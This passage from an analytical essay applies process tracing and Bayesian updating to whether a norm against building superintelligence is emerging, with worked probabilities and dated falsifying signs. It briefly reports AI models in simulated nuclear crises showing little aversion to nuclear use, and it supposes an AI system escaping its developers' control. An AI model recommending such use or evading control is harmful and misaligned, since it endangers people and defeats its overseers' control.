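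Penalties also tend to come late, since somebody has to break the rule first. States can follow a rule to their own disadvantage at any time, but observers often can't recognise this until circumstances change. Finland and Norway looked equally committed to the landmine treaty until Russia became more threatening.

The timing of written rules varied between cases. The ban on torture was in force long before 2001, while American officials felt inhibited about using nuclear weapons even though no treaty prohibited it.

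Some indicators misled observers. Judged by its number of members, the landmine ban looked almost as strong after the five withdrawals as before. He Jiankui's prison sentence was the harshest penalty in any of the cases, but the Chinese state gave up little by imposing it. A long-observed rule can also look strong even if nobody has had much reason to break it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) makes this last objection to the nuclear taboo, pointing out that historians can examine only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the norm may be more fragile than its record suggests. Tannenwald's evidence partly meets this objection because it comes from what officials said as well as from their restraint. The study also simulated nuclear crises with AI models, whose reasoning showed little aversion to using nuclear weapons. That is poor evidence about human leaders, whose aversion may rest partly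 on images of Hiroshima.

The choice of historical cases creates a similar bias, because all four concern norms that formed. They show which signs accompany success, but not how often the same signs appear in campaigns that fail. To estimate that, a researcher would also need a sample of failed campaigns, such as temperance.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Researchers who study a single case can't rerun it, so they look for evidence that can distinguish between rival explanations, a method called process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts such evidence by what follows from finding it and from not finding it.

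A hypothesis has to pass a hoop test to stay in contention. If a murder suspect was in another city at the time, the police can rule him out. If he was in the right city, he passes, but so do thousands of other people. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for a hypothesis, but failing it doesn't rule the hypothesis out. Someone standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too.

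An appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* applies both tests to the nuclear taboo, using invented probabilities. The hoop test is whether officials raised normative objections to using the bomb. They would do so 90 percent of the time if a taboo explained their restraint and 70 percent if it did not, because a leader who feared retaliation might prefer to sound principled. The smoking-gun test is whether people who wanted to use the bomb complained that a norm stood in their way. Such complaints would appear only 20 percent of the time under a taboo, because complaining is risky, and 5 percent without one.

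The example starts with a 40 percent probability that the taboo explains a given case. Finding normative objections raises it to 46 percent, and finding none lowers it to 18 percent. Finding a complaint raises it to 73 percent, while finding none lowers it only to 36 percent. Tannenwald found both kinds of evidence, and on these numbers the complaints are much stronger evidence that the taboo explains the case.

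The other two types of test are the straw in the wind, which slightly raises or lowers confidence in an explanation, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier notes that a single test is rarely doubly decisive in social science.

Collier also warns against treating the types as rigid, and illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer has a surgical knife on him. If such a knife is extraordinary, it is a smoking gun showing that he meant to harm the horse, but if it is merely unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Researchers therefore have to know how common a sign is before they can decide its type.

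### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a prohibition norm is emerging. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. As with the hidden bids in the torture section, the researcher multiplies these odds by a ratio of two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(sign, if norm) / P(sign, if no norm)

If the probability that a norm is emerging starts at 20 percent, the odds are 0.25. A sign with a probability of 0.6 if a norm is emerging and 0.4 if not has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 27 percent. A sign with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 has a ratio of 10, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the probability to 71 percent.

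The stronger sign appears less often than the weaker one, even when the norm is real. It is stronger because it would rarely appear without a norm. The next table adds invented figures for the other two types, again starting from 20 percent.

| Type of test | Chance of the sign if a norm is emerging | Chance if not | Belief if the sign appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
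| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

These probabilities are judgments. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) draws on an approach that treats probabilities as rational degrees of belief, given limited information. Two careful researchers can therefore disagree, but strong evidence narrows their disagreement. The straw in the wind would move a sceptic who starts at 5 percent to 7 percent, and an optimist who starts at 50 percent to 60 percent. Two independent smoking guns would instead move them to 84 and 99 percent.

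People who can't agree on a starting belief may still agree in advance on which signs would favour which explanation. Bennett and Checkel's appendix notes that even this much agreement would have brought scholars somewhat closer together once Tannenwald's evidence came to light.

### Why an executive's call for caution is a weak sign

A chief executive's call for caution is weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that a prohibition norm is emerging. If the norm is emerging, 60 percent is a reasonable guess for the chance of seeing such a call. But the call is also quite likely if only the control norm is growing, and an executive may have reasons to make it even if neither norm is growing.

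Suppose that if no prohibition norm is emerging, there is a 75 percent chance that a control norm is growing and a 25 percent chance that neither is. The probability that an executive calls for caution might be 50 percent if a control norm is growing and 10 percent if neither is, since the call could still reassure regulators or slow down rivals. The overall probability of a call without a prohibition norm is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.4. This matches the figure used for the straw in the wind, so the call raises belief in a prohibition norm from 20 to 27 percent.

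Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 fits this description, because he opposed a halt and his company led the field. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act later that month. This appeal is also easy to explain without a prohibition norm, since executives who expect regulation may prefer one set of international rules.

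Statements of support are weaker evidence of a norm when they respond to one another than when they are independent. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call. If one such statement raises belief that a norm is emerging from 20 to 27 percent, four independent ones would raise it to 56 percent. But three of these executives were responding to the fourth, so the right figure is much closer to 27.

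Simmons and Jo give another reason to discount support from similar people. They compare a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio, which is safer when the same shock does not hit every asset. The four executives compete for the same investors and face many of the same regulators, so a change in the market could end their enthusiasm for caution at once. It would be more informative if Chinese officials, American conservatives and trade unions also supported the norm, because it would be hard to find one self-interested motive that explained all of their support.

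An executive's statement would be a much stronger sign if it said that nobody, including the speaker's own company, should build superintelligence, and the company then cancelled its project. A researcher would still have to check whether the project was already failing.

### What type of test each indicator is

Most indicators can serve as more than one type of test, depending on how specific the indicator is and how mature the norm is supposed to be.

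Some change in how companies justify themselves is a hoop test even for a young norm. If executives still felt no need to excuse the goal of superintelligence after several years of campaigning, it would be hard to argue that a norm was forming. Ordinary safety assurances are straws in the wind. A smoking gun would be a private complaint, like Dulles's about the atomic bomb, from an executive who wanted to build superintelligence but thought others would consider it shameful.

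Renaming and concealment are usually weak evidence of a norm, because companies often rename products and keep secrets for commercial reasons. Concealment is strong evidence when a company hides an attempt to build superintelligence from people who could neither compete with it nor prosecute it.

Written rules are at first only a straw-in-the-wind test, which provides weak evidence of a norm. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) points to bills in the United States and Britain, but a few legislators can introduce a bill without wider support. If the norm is supposed to have spread, endorsement by critical states becomes a hoop test, meaning that the claim fails without it.

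A treaty banning superintelligence would not prove that a norm existed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. A government that expected to lose control of its own system would want a moratorium even if it saw nothing wrong with building superintelligence. To find out whether a treaty reflected a norm, researchers would have to see whether its members condemned cheating that did them no harm.

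Penalties are usually straws too, because the people who impose them tend to have several motives. They are much stronger evidence when the punisher gains nothing. After the Syrian government's chemical attack on Ghouta killed at least 734 people in 2013, nobody, according to Orchard and Wiener, tried to justify it as an exception to the ban on chemical weapons. When the United States bombed a Syrian base after another chemical attack in 2017, Bolivia criticised the bombing as a serious violation of international law but also condemned chemical attacks unequivocally, which loyalty to the United States can't explain.

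The clearest evidence of a norm is a company or state complying with it even when that means giving up something valuable. Finding no such cases is only weak evidence against a norm, because few companies or states ever face that choice.

The closest thing to a doubly decisive test would be a company openly announcing a bid to build superintelligence when it was close to success and had satisfied every outside assessor. The control norm would give nobody a reason to object. If governments, investors and scientists tried to stop the company anyway, and accepted losses to do so, a prohibition norm would be the best explanation. If they congratulated it, there would be little or no prohibition norm. Companies have announced this goal since 2024 without much penalty, but none has yet met these conditions.

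### Signs that would count against a prohibition norm

A falsifying sign is an observation that would be surprising if the norm were emerging (a failed hoop test). To apply the test, researchers need a definition with a deadline. Here, a norm against building superintelligence is emerging if, by the end of 2028, several companies or states that could try to build it, or governments with power over them, treat trying to build it as wrong in itself.

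Simmons and Jo agree with Richard Price that no quantitative rule can determine how much state practice makes a settled norm. The thresholds below are conventions meant to stop anyone from changing the standard later. They all use superintelligence in the strict sense, so a government programme on "Super Intelligence" that covered ordinary AI would not count.

| Actor | What would count against the norm | Date by which to look |
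|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | It announces a state programme to build superintelligence, and within six months fewer than ten other governments object to building it at all | 31 December 2028 |
| UN members | Fewer than five governments have endorsed a ban on superintelligence in an international text | 31 December 2028 |
| G20 governments | They adopt a Manchester Compact that gives nobody the power to refuse development, and at least three of them cite it as a reason to reject a ban | 30 June 2028 |
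| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft | In two successive six-monthly samples of statements, no executive excuses, renames or disowns the goal of building superintelligence | 31 December 2027 |
| A company that has promised to stop if it can't build safely | It drops the promise, and within six months no large investor or customer leaves in protest and fewer than 20 employees resign over it | 31 December 2028 |
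| New companies and their investors | At least three companies founded after 2026 name superintelligence as their goal and raise $1 billion each, and no major investor publicly refuses to fund such a goal on principle | 31 December 2028 |
| American and British legislators | Neither legislature has a live bill to ban superintelligence or recursive self-improvement | 31 December 2027 |

The signs about UN members, company statements and legislators will be settled by their dates whatever happens. The other four depend on events that may never occur. If no state announces a programme, for example, the first sign provides no evidence for or against the norm.

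Five governments is a lenient threshold. The landmine campaign began in 1992, and 50 states attended the Ottawa meeting four years later. The end of 2028 will be just over three years after the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and a campaign with the support of fewer than five governments by then would be far behind the landmine campaign.

The G20 summit in Manchester is due in 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), so a date in mid-2028 leaves governments time to start citing the Manchester Compact if they agree on one. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Any of these could prevent agreement, so the Compact's failure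 would not be evidence about a prohibition norm.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that leading AI development brings prestige, whereas chemical weapons bring stigma, so restraint in AI looks like weakness. The companies' boasts in 2025 fit this argument better than their excuses in 2026 do. If the argument still holds, we should expect some of these signs. New companies will have no trouble raising money to build superintelligence, and a company that drops a promise to stop will lose very little.

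The threshold of five governments illustrates how much one sign should count. If the chance of missing it is 15 percent when a norm is emerging and 80 percent when it isn't, missing it would lower a researcher's confidence that a norm is emerging from 20 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. Researchers should not multiply the likelihood ratios for all seven signs together, though, because the signs are not independent: governments that refuse to endorse a ban are also unlikely to protest against a state programme. A reasonable rule is to give up the claim that a norm is emerging if two signs appear, one from governments or legislators and one from companies or investors. Researchers could return to the claim if new evidence appeared.

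### Signs that would confirm it

Any of the following would be hard to explain without a prohibition norm, and the end of 2028 is a sensible date by which to look for them:

- Leaked messages or court documents show that executives at two or more competing companies wanted to pursue superintelligence but held back or hid the goal because others would think it wrong.
- A leading company that is able to continue abandons its bid for at least a year, while a rival goes ahead and no law, court or shortage of money forces it to stop.
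- A government stops one of its own leading companies from pursuing superintelligence, although the company has passed every safety test, and accepts the loss of jobs and revenue.
- The United States or China, while believing itself ahead, signs a treaty with a clause like the first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that article, no party may develop superintelligence or seek to do so by any means, and every party must at least not impede reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

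The treaty is the weakest of the four, for the reason Roussel and colleagues give. Scher and colleagues also compare their article with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but note that the older treaty restricts a weapon that already exists. A government that signed the new one would be giving up something it had never had, so outsiders would find it hard to judge how much it was sacrificing.

None of these signs is likely to appear by 2028 even if a norm is emerging, so their absence by then would be only weak evidence against one. The lawsuit by Public Citizen and others could reveal the first sign if the court orders the companies to hand over internal messages.

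### Signs that fit only the control norm

Audits, incident reports, resident evaluators and delays that end when safeguards improve are evidence of the control norm. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) likewise separates pragmatic proposals, such as licensing, transparency and international oversight, from laws that would ban superintelligence. A researcher should not count these measures toward the score for a prohibition, except for licensing by a body that could refuse to let anyone build superintelligence.

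They may even count against a prohibition norm. Bennett and Checkel's appendix explains how evidence can be consistent with a theory and still make it less likely. A detective suspects a trained killer and a jealous lover equally. The killer owns ten weapons, including a gun, and is equally likely to have used any of them. The lover could have used only a gun or a knife, with equal likelihood. If the victim was shot, the killer could still be guilty, but the chance falls from one in two to one in six, because the lover was five times as likely to use a gun.

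A new law requiring safety tests could work in the same way. Suppose governments would pass one 30 percent of the time if a prohibition norm were emerging, because some of them would be moving towards bans instead, and 60 percent of the time if one were not. Seeing the law pass would then halve the odds that a prohibition norm is emerging and lower its probability from 20 to 11 percent.

These figures are open to challenge, because the two norms can grow together. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. A government that passes a testing law this year could support a ban in three years. Someone who expects this should treat the law as equally likely under both hypotheses and leave the belief at 20 percent, though raising it would be hard to justify.

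When an event breaks two norms, observers can learn from which one officials invoke. Syria's chemical attacks broke the ban on chemical weapons and also fell under the "responsibility to protect", which covers crimes against humanity. Orchard and Wiener found that the Obama and Trump administrations both treated the attacks mainly as a breach of the chemical weapons ban, even while calling them atrocities. The next time an AI system escapes its developers' control, researchers should record whether governments blame the company for guarding the system badly or for building it at all.

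### Whether the theory can lose

The torture case raised the charge that researchers will find an emerging norm whether companies are open or secretive. Simmons and Jo cite scholars who did reason this way, writing that even denial "suggests the entrapment power of an emerging norm". Bennett and Checkel's appendix also allows an exception to its own hoop test for the nuclear taboo. If officials never raised normative objections, that would count against the taboo, unless the taboo was so strong that nobody could discuss using the bomb.

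Part of this reasoning fails because nobody can, without contradiction, expect to become more confident whatever happens. In the worked example, the straw in the wind appears 44 percent of the time and raises belief from 20 percent to 27 percent. The other 56 percent of the time it does not appear, and belief falls to 14 percent. As with any sign, the average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 20 percent.

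Researchers also have to set a date after which they stop excusing contrary evidence on the grounds that a norm is at an early stage. The companies' openness in 2025 was only slight evidence against a norm, but by the end of 2028 an emerging norm should have made at least some of them hesitate. If they had a 40 percent chance of still being just as open with a norm and a 95 percent chance without one, continued openness would lower the probability of an emerging norm from 20 percent to about 10 percent. A researcher who wants to allow more time should have to name a new date and start from a lower probability.

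The secrecy half of the charge has a similar answer, which is to check the interpretation against other people's reactions. In the Syrian case, even critics of the American response condemned chemical weapons, so observers did not have to infer from the government's denials alone that it recognised a norm. If an AI company hides an attempt to build superintelligence and nobody objects when it is discovered, commercial secrecy is a better explanation than stigma.

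*Why norms rarely die* argues that scholars announce the death of norms too readily, because they study each norm in isolation and rely too heavily on compliance. It argues that norms more often change or give way to others within a larger structure. This is probably true, but it would let a supporter of the prohibition norm claim success if companies built superintelligence under strict supervision, on the grounds that the prohibition had become the control norm. The definitions therefore have to stay fixed. If governments come to accept that anyone may build superintelligence with enough care, the prohibition norm has failed, even if the campaign for it helped to produce the rules on care.
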